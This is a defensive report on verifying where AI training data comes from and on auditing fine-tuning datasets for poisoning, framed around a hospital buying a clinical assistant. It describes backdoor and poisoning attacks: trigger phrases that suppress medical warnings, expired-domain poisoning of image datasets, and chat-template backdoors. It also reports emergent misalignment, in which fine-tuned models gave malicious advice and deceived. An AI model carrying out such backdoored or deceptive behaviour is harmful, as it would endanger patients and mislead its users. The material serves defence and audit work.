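Provenance is hardest to record for web text. A developer might truthfully describe a dataset as "web crawl, January to March 2025", but that description would be equally true if the crawl had picked up 250 poisoned documents. A better record includes every web address, along with the time of each download because an address can change hands. But an address does not identify the author, as the spread of Chinese state-coordinated news to other websites showed.

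The origin of machine-written examples includes the history of the model that wrote them. The G7 working group asks for the method that produced any synthetic data, so the vendor can name the model that wrote its 5,000 examples and keep the prompts. But CISA expects an ordinary SBOM to include the components of components, and the same principle would require a record for that model too. The vendor cannot complete this record. It used the model over the internet and never had the weights, so it cannot compute their hash, and the operator may have updated the model partway through the work. The vendor could avoid the problem by leaving these examples out, which would shrink its dataset by 6.25%.

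A model can also have several parents. Some developers merge models by combining their weights, and others use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of another. The working group includes distillation in a model's lineage but does not mention merging. The number of ancestors grows quickly. If every model had two parents, a model would have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 ancestors over three generations. Even if each ancestor had a 90% chance of a complete record, the chance that all 14 records were complete would be only 23%.

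Whoever writes a record may also make a mistake or lie. A digital signature does not rule this out, and CISA treats a record's accuracy and completeness as separate from whether it is signed. This is a particular problem when the base model's developer writes the record, because the developer is one of the possible attackers in the threat model.

One partial remedy is to create the record automatically during training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this by capturing the datasets, software environment and hashes in a signed file. This makes it harder to forget a dataset or leave one out afterwards. The buyer can look for the G7 element "generation context", where the record's author states when in the product's life they made it. But a dishonest contractor's examples would still appear in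 an automatic record as an ordinary dataset with a valid hash.

### How complete the records are

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, with error rates above 50%. The figures are old, but a licence is one of the simplest things to record about a dataset, and it is much harder to establish who wrote the contents.

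*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest broad survey of large developers, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

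Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Twenty of the indicators concern data. For each way a company acquires data, such as licensing it or generating it with another model, one indicator covers the company's five largest sources. Even if a company met all 20, a buyer could still be unable to trace a particular document.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies that let anyone download their models do not always disclose much about how they made them. Among these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index covers only information that companies make public or submit for publication, so a large customer might learn more under a confidentiality agreement. The hospital group's vendor downloaded its base model without a contract, so it has little leverage to ask for that.

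Researchers have also measured documentation on Hugging Face. Their results look contradictory until one sees what each of them counted.

| What researchers looked for | Models they examined | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| A model card, the page that describes a model | The 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | 99.6% |
| Any information about datasets | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | 39.35% |
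| A label naming the base model | 1,922,385, mostly with no "likes" from users | 29.6% |
| A label naming the training datasets | The same 1,922,385 | 7.1% |
| A description with real content | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | 0.22% |

The first row comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Nearly all the popular models had a model card, but the cards varied greatly in quality and structure. A rule that only required one would therefore change almost nothing for these models.

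*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) is the source of the two rows on labels. The 29.6% figure for base models leaves out models trained from scratch, which have no base model to name, so the other 70.4% did not necessarily omit anything. The 7.1% figure for training data is harder to excuse because every trained model learned from some data. Many of these models are probably experiments that nobody else uses, which may partly explain why the figure is so much lower than the 39.35% for models with more downloads. Researchers also looked for different things in the two studies, so the gap does not measure the effect of popularity alone.

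The remaining two rows are from Erfan and colleagues, who used a tool from OWASP to turn each model's public page into a bill of materials and score it out of 100. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, with an average of 54.31. They overstate how complete the records were, because every file earned 20 points just for having the required basic structure. The average for the model card section, which includes training data, limitations and safety, was 19.51%.

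Nearly all of the 97,940 records had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder. A regulator that checked only whether the field was empty would have passed almost all of them.

Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 records. The tool probably failed to find this information, since it is hard to believe that no developer described its model's intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the tool extracts information may have affected their results. Their figures therefore describe what an automatic tool can recover from public pages, which is less than a careful reader would find. These figures may be more relevant to a regulator that wants to check thousands of products by machine.

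The hospital group has only one product to check, so it can ignore overall scores and test the vendor's records directly. It could pick 60 of the 80,000 examples at random and ask the vendor to trace each one to the hospital, writer or model that produced it. If the vendor had lost track of 5% of the examples, the sample would include at least one of those lost examples about 95% of the time. A vendor that passes has probably kept good records, but its data could still be poisoned. If the dataset contained 50 poisoned examples, the sample would have only about a 4% chance of including any.

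## Checking that data and weights have not been altered

A provenance record can list the hash of every file in a product, but this only helps if someone recomputes the hashes and compares them. The comparison takes little computation. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. If someone changed a dose in one of the vendor's examples from 5 mg to 50 mg, the file's new hash would look nothing like the old one.

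In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting training data, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). If the hospital group's vendor followed the advice and also signed its finished model, the work would go like this:

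1. The vendor freezes the 80,000 examples. Anyone who corrects an example after that creates a new version and leaves the old one in place.
2. Software computes a hash for each file and writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. A named employee signs the manifest. Whoever makes a later change signs the new version.
4. Just before training, software checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. If anything fails to match, the vendor stops the training and audits the whole dataset.
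5. The vendor hashes and signs the files of the finished assistant in the same way.
6. The hospital group's server repeats the check every time it loads the assistant, and refuses to load files that fail. For a model of 16 gigabytes, this usually takes a minute or less.

The signature matters because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash listed next to it. The signer creates the signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the linked public key. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

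### A common format for signing models

A large model can consist of dozens of files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to sign them all together. The signer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). One signature can cover the weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets, so an attacker cannot combine new weights with an old settings file without being detected. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

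The signature should cover everything that comes with the weights, including separate files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in another part of a model's package without changing the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code that comes with them.

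Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To verify a model, a customer downloads it and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs one command. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool, since a tampered tool could accept an altered model.

Signing is still fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of version 1.0 of OpenSSF's free tool in April 2025. The October release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha", a term developers use for early software. Google (2025) described building signing into the upload process of model-hosting sites as a plan. If the vendor's base model has no signature, the vendor can still record the model's hash on the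 day of the download, which would expose any later change but not earlier tampering.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the file is the one the signer approved, provided nobody has stolen the signer's private key. It does not prove that the training data was clean. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on 250 poisoned documents and signs the result, every customer's signature check will succeed even though the model has a backdoor.

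To help fill this gap, the guidance from NSA and its partners advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate in which the provider of a dataset or model attests that it is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a provider that has never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. The hospital group should ask what the provider searched for and how.

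A valid signature also means little unless the buyer checks whose it is. Anyone, including an attacker, can create a pair of keys and sign a file. The OpenSSF tool therefore lets the buyer specify which signer to expect.

### Incidents on model-hosting sites

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of its author's account name and a title. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register that account name again and upload a different model under the old title. For *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded their own models. Both cloud services deployed the replacements, which gave the researchers access to the machines running them.

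An author can also transfer a model to a new account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name, so software that uses it keeps working and customers may never notice the move. If the old account disappears and an attacker registers its name, the same software starts downloading the attacker's model without interruption.

This was a demonstration, and Saraf and Balassiano removed their code afterwards. They had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment. They also found thousands of open-source projects containing names that could be taken over. A hash check would have caught the replacement in each of these cases if the customer had recorded the original model's hash. A check for the original author's signature would also have caught it, if the original model was signed.

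A hash would have been less useful against a fake model page that appeared in May 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone copied the page of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text, and published the copy under a similar name. The download included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić) reports that the page recorded 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Glitchwire reports that the researchers who found the page suspect someone inflated the count, so the number of victims may be much lower.

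A customer who had never downloaded the genuine model would have had no earlier hash to compare against, and a hash copied from the fake page would have matched the fake file. The right check here is the signer's identity, because a customer who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the download. If a developer does not sign its models, the customer can at least follow the link from the developer's own website.

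Both cases involved malicious software rather than a backdoor in the weights. An attacker could deliver a backdoored model in the same way.

### Why a list of web addresses is not a fixed dataset

Hashing a dataset requires a copy of it. Many large image collections contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images again, perhaps years after the list's maintainer looked at them.

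Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of exploiting this delay. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and decide what appears at its addresses. The researchers estimated that for $60 a year an attacker could control at least 0.01% (about 41,000) of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M.

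Replacing far fewer images can be enough. In a closed experiment, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the images and trained a model on the altered dataset. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified a picture they had chosen. They also bought some expired domains, left them empty and counted the requests, from which they concluded that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets over six months. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

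Their remedy is for the maintainer to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address. The downloading software then discards any image that does not match. This stops the attack completely, but it also throws away a lot of good data, because resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash too. The researchers tested the remedy on Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018:

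| Images in Conceptual Captions | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online and identical to the original | 1.1 million | 33% |

A developer who applied the check would lose 1.8 million images that were still available. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but Carlini and colleagues say it would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

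Six of the ten datasets have since added hashes, and the most popular downloading tool now has an option to check them. But three datasets released after the researchers first published their warning do not include hashes. A regulator could ask whether the developer used a dataset with hashes and turned on the check.

Hashes do not help if the data was already bad when the maintainer saved it. Wikipedia publishes regular copies of all its articles, and a malicious edit that editors undo within minutes may still end up in one of them. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each copy back while editors review it. On English Wikipedia, editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the number that get through by a factor of five.

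Text gathered from across the web has no trusted original to compare it with. NSA and its partners advise organisations that cannot vet such data not to use it for now. The hospital group's vendor can hardly follow this advice, because it needs a base model and developers train most of those on web text. The base model's developer can keep and hash a copy of everything it downloads. This would at least ensure that an auditor later searches the same text the model was trained on.

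### Guarding against insiders

A signature protects a file only after someone signs it. An insider can tamper with the file before then, for instance by changing a patient's record before the hospital exports it, or by replacing the assistant's weights between training and signing.

Access logs for the hospital's 60,000 records show who changed each record and when. Edits made after the patient went home deserve the most attention, because staff have fewer reasons to make any then. If 1% of the records had such an edit, reviewing those 600 would take someone a few days. The people who can edit records must not be able to edit the log. NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that users can add to but not change, so that no single person can alter data without leaving a trace. They accept that organisations sometimes have to delete old data, and each deletion should then have its own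 entry.

Two-person approval means that nobody can put a change to the data, training code or weights into use until both they and a colleague have signed it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and carelessness is the bigger worry. Reviewers are unlikely to reread 15,000 examples when the contractor sends a corrected batch, but most can read the 12 that differ from the last version. The vendor's software should therefore show reviewers exactly what changed.

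The vendor can also have its training system sign a statement of what it did. For ordinary software, a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers this. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean on the developer site GitHub, distinguishes three documents that are easy to confuse. A model signature helps a buyer verify that the files are authentic and unaltered, a build attestation describes how the model was made, and a bill of materials lists what went into it.

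An attestation for the assistant would give the hashes of the base model, the 80,000 examples, the training code and the finished weights. If an engineer replaced the weights after training, their hash would no longer match the one in the attestation. If someone added 50 examples just before training, the dataset's hash would differ from the frozen version's. However, whoever controls the training system, which could be a dishonest vendor, may be able to make it sign a false attestation.

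### Why an auditor cannot rebuild the model and compare

If an auditor checked the vendor's statement by retraining the model on the same data, the new model's hash would almost certainly differ from the original's, even if the vendor had been honest.

Rounding can make the weights differ slightly each time the same training is run. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split each sum into parts that may finish in a different order each time. Training involves an enormous number of these sums, and each step starts from the result of the last, so tiny differences spread through all the weights.

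The other obstacle is computing power. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every training run would need as much of it as all AI developers combined.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues propose a procedure that needs less computation. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training, as many developers already do. It then gives a verifier the checkpoints, the training data in the order the model received it, the code and the settings. The verifier uses these to test whether the declared data produced the final weights.

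The developer must also derive the random choices in training from the data. It combines the hashes of all the training examples into one number, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example would produce a completely different order. A developer that deleted suspicious documents from its declaration after training would fail the check, because the checkpoints would not match the new order.

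| What the verifier recomputes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The starting weights and the order of the data, from the hashes | A declaration that the developer changed after training |
| How well each checkpoint predicts a 1% sample of the declared data | Checkpoints that the developer made up, or declared data that it never used |
| How far the weights moved between checkpoints | A large amount of undeclared data in one part of the run |
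| A few parts of the training, each from one checkpoint to the next | Undeclared data in those parts |

The second test works because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on, and this effect fades as training continues. If the developer trained on the declared text between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict that text better than the earlier one. In the last test, the verifier accepts small differences caused by rounding and looks for larger ones.

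All the tests except retraining add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. Retraining requires more. The researchers' main experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and divided its training into 18 parts. Repeating two parts would take 11% of the original computation. If the undeclared data were all in one part, two parts chosen at random would have only an 11% chance of including it.

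The researchers say that the procedure misses small additions of data and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Each part of the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens, and the smallest addition in that experiment was 5% of one part, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in the October 2025 study came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly one-sixtieth as much. If the training of that study's largest model were also split into 18 parts, those documents would make up 0.003% of one part.

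The hospital group's vendor could offer a more thorough check, because fine-tuning on 80,000 examples is a small enough job for an auditor to repeat in full. But 50 undeclared examples would be only 0.06% of that run, and the GPT-2 results give no evidence that such a small difference would stand out from the rounding. The procedure also does not work for reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training in which the model learns from its own attempts, because the developer cannot list those attempts in advance.

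A developer may also refuse to hand over its data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, suggests that the trust could do the checking itself or use outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), another proposal in which the verifier repeats only selected parts of the training, assumes that developers will probably not reveal their data.

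Even a perfect proof that a model was trained on the declared dataset would not show that the data was clean. An honest developer would pass every test even if the dataset included web pages that an outsider had poisoned. With the proof, though, an auditor would know that this was the right dataset to search.

### Attested hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a secure enclave, that even the computer's owner cannot easily tamper with. The chip hashes the code and data that enter the enclave and signs the result with a key built in by its manufacturer. The NSA and its partners recommend enclaves for processing sensitive data. If the vendor fine-tuned the assistant inside one, the chip could sign a statement linking the hashes of the base model, the examples and the code to the hash of the finished weights.

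The verifier would check the chip's signature, hash the declared files and compare the hashes with the chip's. This would take almost no computation, because the verifier would not need to repeat any training. Most of the work would fall to the vendor, which would have to run the whole job on suitable chips. In principle the check could detect any omission, because even one extra example in the training data would change its hash. This depends on the approved code reading only the files that the chip has hashed. It also depends on the chip being secure, so the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the vendor.

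There is no settled way to check for alterations all the way from the training data to the model's answers. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif notes that current model signing does not cover where the training data came from. The draft proposes an unbroken chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer the model gives, but it is one person's proposal, not an agreed standard.

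For now, the hospital group can reasonably require hashes, signatures and access logs, and count an attested fine-tuning run in a vendor's favour. Attestation would confirm that the vendor used the 80,000 examples it declared and no others. It would not reveal whether a dishonest contractor had written 50 of them, so somebody still has to examine the examples.

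## Auditing a fine-tuning dataset

Suppose one of the labelling contractor's 40 writers is dishonest and has written 100 examples that teach the assistant to leave out a warning whenever a certain phrase appears in a patient's notes. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that 100 examples could be enough to create a backdoor. These examples make up 0.125% of the vendor's 80,000, and each one looks like an ordinary discharge letter.

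Any single check may well miss poisoned examples, so a sensible audit runs cheap checks on every example first, then more expensive ones on a few. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a dataset of this size.

| Step | Rough cost | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the version | Minutes | Any change that someone makes after the audit |
| 2. Split the examples by source | An hour with good records, weeks without them | A source whose examples differ from the rest |
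| 3. Remove duplicates | Minutes of computing | One poisoned example that someone copied many times |
| 4. Search for rare repeated phrases and odd pairings of notes and instructions | A few days for an engineer and a clinician | A trigger made of fixed words, and instructions that leave something out |
| 5. Screen every example with a model | Hours of computing, then days or weeks of reading | Examples that look wrong or unusual |
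| 6. Read a random sample | Two weeks of a clinician's time for 2,400 examples | Anything a clinician would recognise, including attacks nobody thought of |
| 7. Fine-tune with and without each source | Four training runs instead of one, plus testing | The source of a behaviour that testers have noticed |

The first three steps are mostly preparation. If the vendor has frozen and hashed its examples, the first step is already done, and the auditor only has to confirm that the hash matches the dataset used for training. The provenance record makes the second step quick.

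Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list removing duplicates as one defence against someone who can alter training data. If 100 poisoned examples are copies of one letter, removing duplicates leaves only one. The auditor should keep a list of what was removed, since 100 copies of an odd letter may be a sign of poisoning. The auditor should also remove an example only when all of it matches another, because legitimate discharge letters share many stock sentences.

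### Repeated phrases and odd pairings

In the fourth step, software lists phrases that occur in, say, 20 or more examples from one source and almost never in other sources. Most of these will be harmless, such as the name of a ward or a writer's favourite expression. For each phrase, the software then compares the accompanying instructions with those for similar patients.

For example, the dataset might contain 3,000 letters to patients who had the same operation. When the notes lack a certain phrase, 98% of the letters tell the patient to come back if they develop a fever, compared with only 5 out of 100 when the notes contain it. A reviewer couldn't detect this from a single letter, because doctors sometimes have a good reason to leave out a warning. The comparison requires a list of the warnings that clinicians expect for each diagnosis, which the hospital group also needs for checking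 the assistant's drafts.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested a simpler search that flags examples containing words much more common in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. On a standard backdoor dataset with an odd word as its trigger, the search found every poisoned example with no false alarms. It would do much worse with a trigger that isn't a fixed word or phrase.

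### How many false alarms a screen raises

A screen gives every example a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose the vendor's screen catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag 90 of the 100 poisoned examples and 799 of the 79,900 clean ones. Only about one in ten flagged examples would be poisoned.

The screen is still useful, because a clinician could read all 889 flagged examples in about 30 hours, at two minutes each, and would find poisoned examples 80 times as often as in a random sample. The vendor could instead delete every flagged example, which would remove 1% of the clean data and leave 10 poisoned examples. That is fewer than the 20 that were enough in some of the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, although nobody has shown that 10 are harmless. A clean dataset would also produce 800 flags, so a large number of flags is not evidence of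 an attack.

Real screens often raise more false alarms than this. Draganov and colleagues had a language model look for suspicious themes in a sample of the data, then remove the examples that matched them. This screen caught every poisoned example in the standard backdoor dataset, but it also flagged 6% of the clean examples there and 7.8% of the examples in a dataset with no poison. For the vendor, those rates would produce 4,800 to 6,200 false alarms, which would take at least four weeks to read.

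Other screens examine each example's gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a poisoned example has to teach a model both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and output, so its gradient should spread over more directions than a clean example's. The paper's screen measures this spread in 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so checking the vendor's whole dataset would take about an hour at most.

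It caught all the poisoned examples in 16 combinations of dataset and attack, but its F1 score on one of the four datasets was only 70% to 73%. Since it missed nothing, that score means it wrongly flagged about 8% to 10% of the clean examples. The test conditions were also easier than the vendor's. One example in ten was poisoned in the main tests, and one in a hundred at the lowest level the researchers report. All the poisoned answers contained the same misleading text about a web link, which is a much cruder change than leaving out a sentence about fever.

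A screen's detection rate also depends heavily on the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for captioned images, which caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets. Three other filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average on the same datasets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which most filter settings found no poisoned examples, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.378. Draganov and colleagues also built poisoned datasets on which none of their main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even with full knowledge of the attack.

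A vendor that advertises a 90% detection rate should say which attacks it tested and how many clean examples its screen flagged at the same threshold. Researchers often leave out these false alarms. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of a related kind of filter, which checks documents that a model looks up while answering. Twelve of the evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use.

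The hospital group can get better numbers by running its own trial. A clinician writes 100 test examples, each with a dangerous omission, and mixes them into a copy of the dataset. The group then counts how many the vendor's screen and readers find. The vendor must delete that copy afterwards so that nobody trains on it by mistake.

### How many examples to read

Reading a random sample is slow, but it doesn't depend on anyone guessing what the attack looks like. Each example drawn from the vendor's dataset has a 99.875% chance of being clean. If an auditor reads *n* examples, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is about

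1 − 0.99875ⁿ.

The reader must also recognise the poisoned example, and the last column of the table assumes that they recognise half of those they see.

| Examples read | Chance of including a poisoned one | Chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 46% |
| 2,400 | 95% | 78% |
| 4,800 | 99.8% | 95% |

At two minutes each, 2,400 examples take 80 hours to read, and all 80,000 would take one person more than a year. The hospital group wanted an audit that could detect poisoning when only 50 examples were poisoned. That doubles the work, because the auditor would have to read about 4,800 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example. A rule that judges a dataset by a random sample, as China's does, also needs a large sample to catch so few poisoned examples reliably.

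Splitting the dataset by source can save a lot of reading if the auditor has a reason to suspect one source. If all 100 poisoned examples are among the contractor's 15,000, the auditor needs to read only about 450 of the contractor's examples for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example. Finding one is usually enough, because the auditor can then use the vendor's list of writers to find the other examples by the same person. If the auditor has no reason to suspect one source over the others, splitting the dataset saves nothing, since covering each of the three sources equally well means reading about 2,400 examples in total.

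None of this works for pretraining data. If a developer's 250 million documents included the 250 poisoned ones from the October 2025 study, an auditor who read a million at random would come across one of them on average. At one document a minute, this would take almost nine years of full-time work. The hypothetical screen would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned documents, but also 2.5 million harmless ones.

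### Fine-tuning with and without each source

In the last step, the vendor fine-tunes the base model once on all the examples and then three more times, leaving out a different source each time. It gives all four models the same test prompts. If the model trained without the contractor's examples never leaves out the fever warning and the other three sometimes do, those examples are the likely cause.

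*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to trace what a model had learned back to its training data. The researchers removed every training example with a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction, trained a second model on the rest and checked whether it still handled that construction correctly. They also describe earlier work in which models learned a construction even after it had been removed from the training data, apparently by learning from related sentences. A behaviour may therefore have come partly from one source even if it persists when that source is removed.

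A model trained without the contractor's 15,000 examples may perform worse simply because it had less data. To measure this effect, the vendor needs a fifth model, trained without 15,000 randomly chosen examples. Results also vary from one training run to the next, so a small difference between two models means little.

Like an acceptance test, the experiment will miss a backdoor if no prompt contains the trigger. It is therefore most useful after an earlier step has found a suspicious phrase to include in the prompts.

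### Auditing agents

A language model with the right tools can carry out several of these steps by itself. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent that could read the fine-tuning data, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, run tests and write code. At the end of each audit, the agent gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

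They tested it on eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each one 20 times. The malicious datasets included a backdoor, coded messages and a set of 1,000 examples, 1% of them malicious. OpenAI's content filter had flagged nothing in most of the malicious datasets. The table shows how many audits of malicious jobs raised an alarm at thresholds that allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of harmless jobs.

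| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Everything except running code | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 56.2% | 60.1% |

These figures count whole fine-tuning jobs, so they are not comparable with the share of poisoned examples that a screen catches. An agent that flags the vendor's dataset may not have found all 100 examples.

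The 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs and 1% is a single audit. That explains how the detection rate could fall to 4.2% when the agent could not run code, even though detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate hardly differ. The safer conclusions are that reading the data helped far more than questioning the models alone, and that the agent missed at least two in five malicious jobs.

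The agent gave the backdoored dataset some of its highest scores, but the trigger was a conspicuous marker. It found the 1% of examples that were malicious only when other models first summarised the whole dataset for it in pieces. The hospital group's 100 poisoned examples would be an eighth of that share. The agent also gave high scores to a harmless dataset about proteins and disease because it mistook the contents for false medical information, so a hospital could expect similar false alarms.

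A basic audit cost about $1 and the fine-tuning job cost $120 on average, so the vendor can afford to repeat the audit. When Egler and colleagues gave the results of ten audits to another agent for a final judgement, it detected 49.4% of the malicious jobs with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

### Two older methods

Auditors cannot currently rely on spectral signatures or influence functions to show that a fine-tuning dataset is free of backdoors, although proposals for auditing training data often mention both methods.

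Spectral signatures, a detection method from 2018, uses the long list of numbers that a model computes for each example. Poisoned examples tend to share an unusual pattern in these numbers, so an auditor can look for the direction in which the examples differ most and remove those furthest along it. A related method, activation clustering, sorts the lists into groups and looks for a suspicious one. Zhao and colleagues point out that many such methods were meant for images or for sorting text into categories. These methods also depend on comparing examples with each other, which is harder when very few are poisoned. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering stopped the attack by Draganov and colleagues.

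Influence functions start from a model's output and look for the training examples responsible for it. They come from statistics, and researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The aim is to estimate how the output would change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again, without doing the training. The estimate is

influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example),

where g(example) is the example's gradient, g(output) is the gradient for the output under investigation, and H⁻¹ corrects for the fact that the model is much more sensitive to some changes in its weights than to others. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with billions of weights nobody can compute it exactly, and researchers use approximations.

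Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these approximations on small models where they knew which training examples had taught a given fact or grammatical rule. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the fact or rule. They also cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, an ordinary keyword search found such documents more reliably than influence scores did. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in large language models the estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing the data.

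Influence scores can still help an auditor decide which training examples to read first, but only after somebody has noticed a bad output, because the method starts from that output.

### When no single example looks wrong

Several experiments since 2025 show that poisoned examples don't always contain something wrong, so any step that checks examples one at a time can miss them.

In the mildest case, an expert could spot a flaw in the data but not predict its effect on the model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming tasks with insecure answers. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the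 prompts requested as teaching material. Egler and colleagues write that training on bad advice in one field can have the same effect. An auditor who finds a batch of careless discharge letters should therefore treat it as a possible cause of wider misbehavior, as well as a quality problem.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in late 2025 by some of the same researchers, reported further cases. In one, as summarised by Draganov and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on facts about Hitler took on his persona. Draganov and colleagues also tried to filter two datasets from this work. A language model given a full description of the attack flagged every poisoned example in both. A search for unusual words, tuned on a clean version of the same data, found every poisoned example in one dataset and none in the other. Poisoned examples can therefore be easy to find if an auditor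 knows their purpose, but auditors normally don't have that information.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) describes a backdoor planted using examples whose answers contained nothing harmful. The backdoor's effect levelled off at about 50 such examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000.

Subliminal learning is the most extreme case. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on only the numbers from its output. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's preference, although a clinician reading every training example would find only numbers. Of the eight attacks in the study by Egler and colleagues, the auditing agent detected subliminal learning least often.

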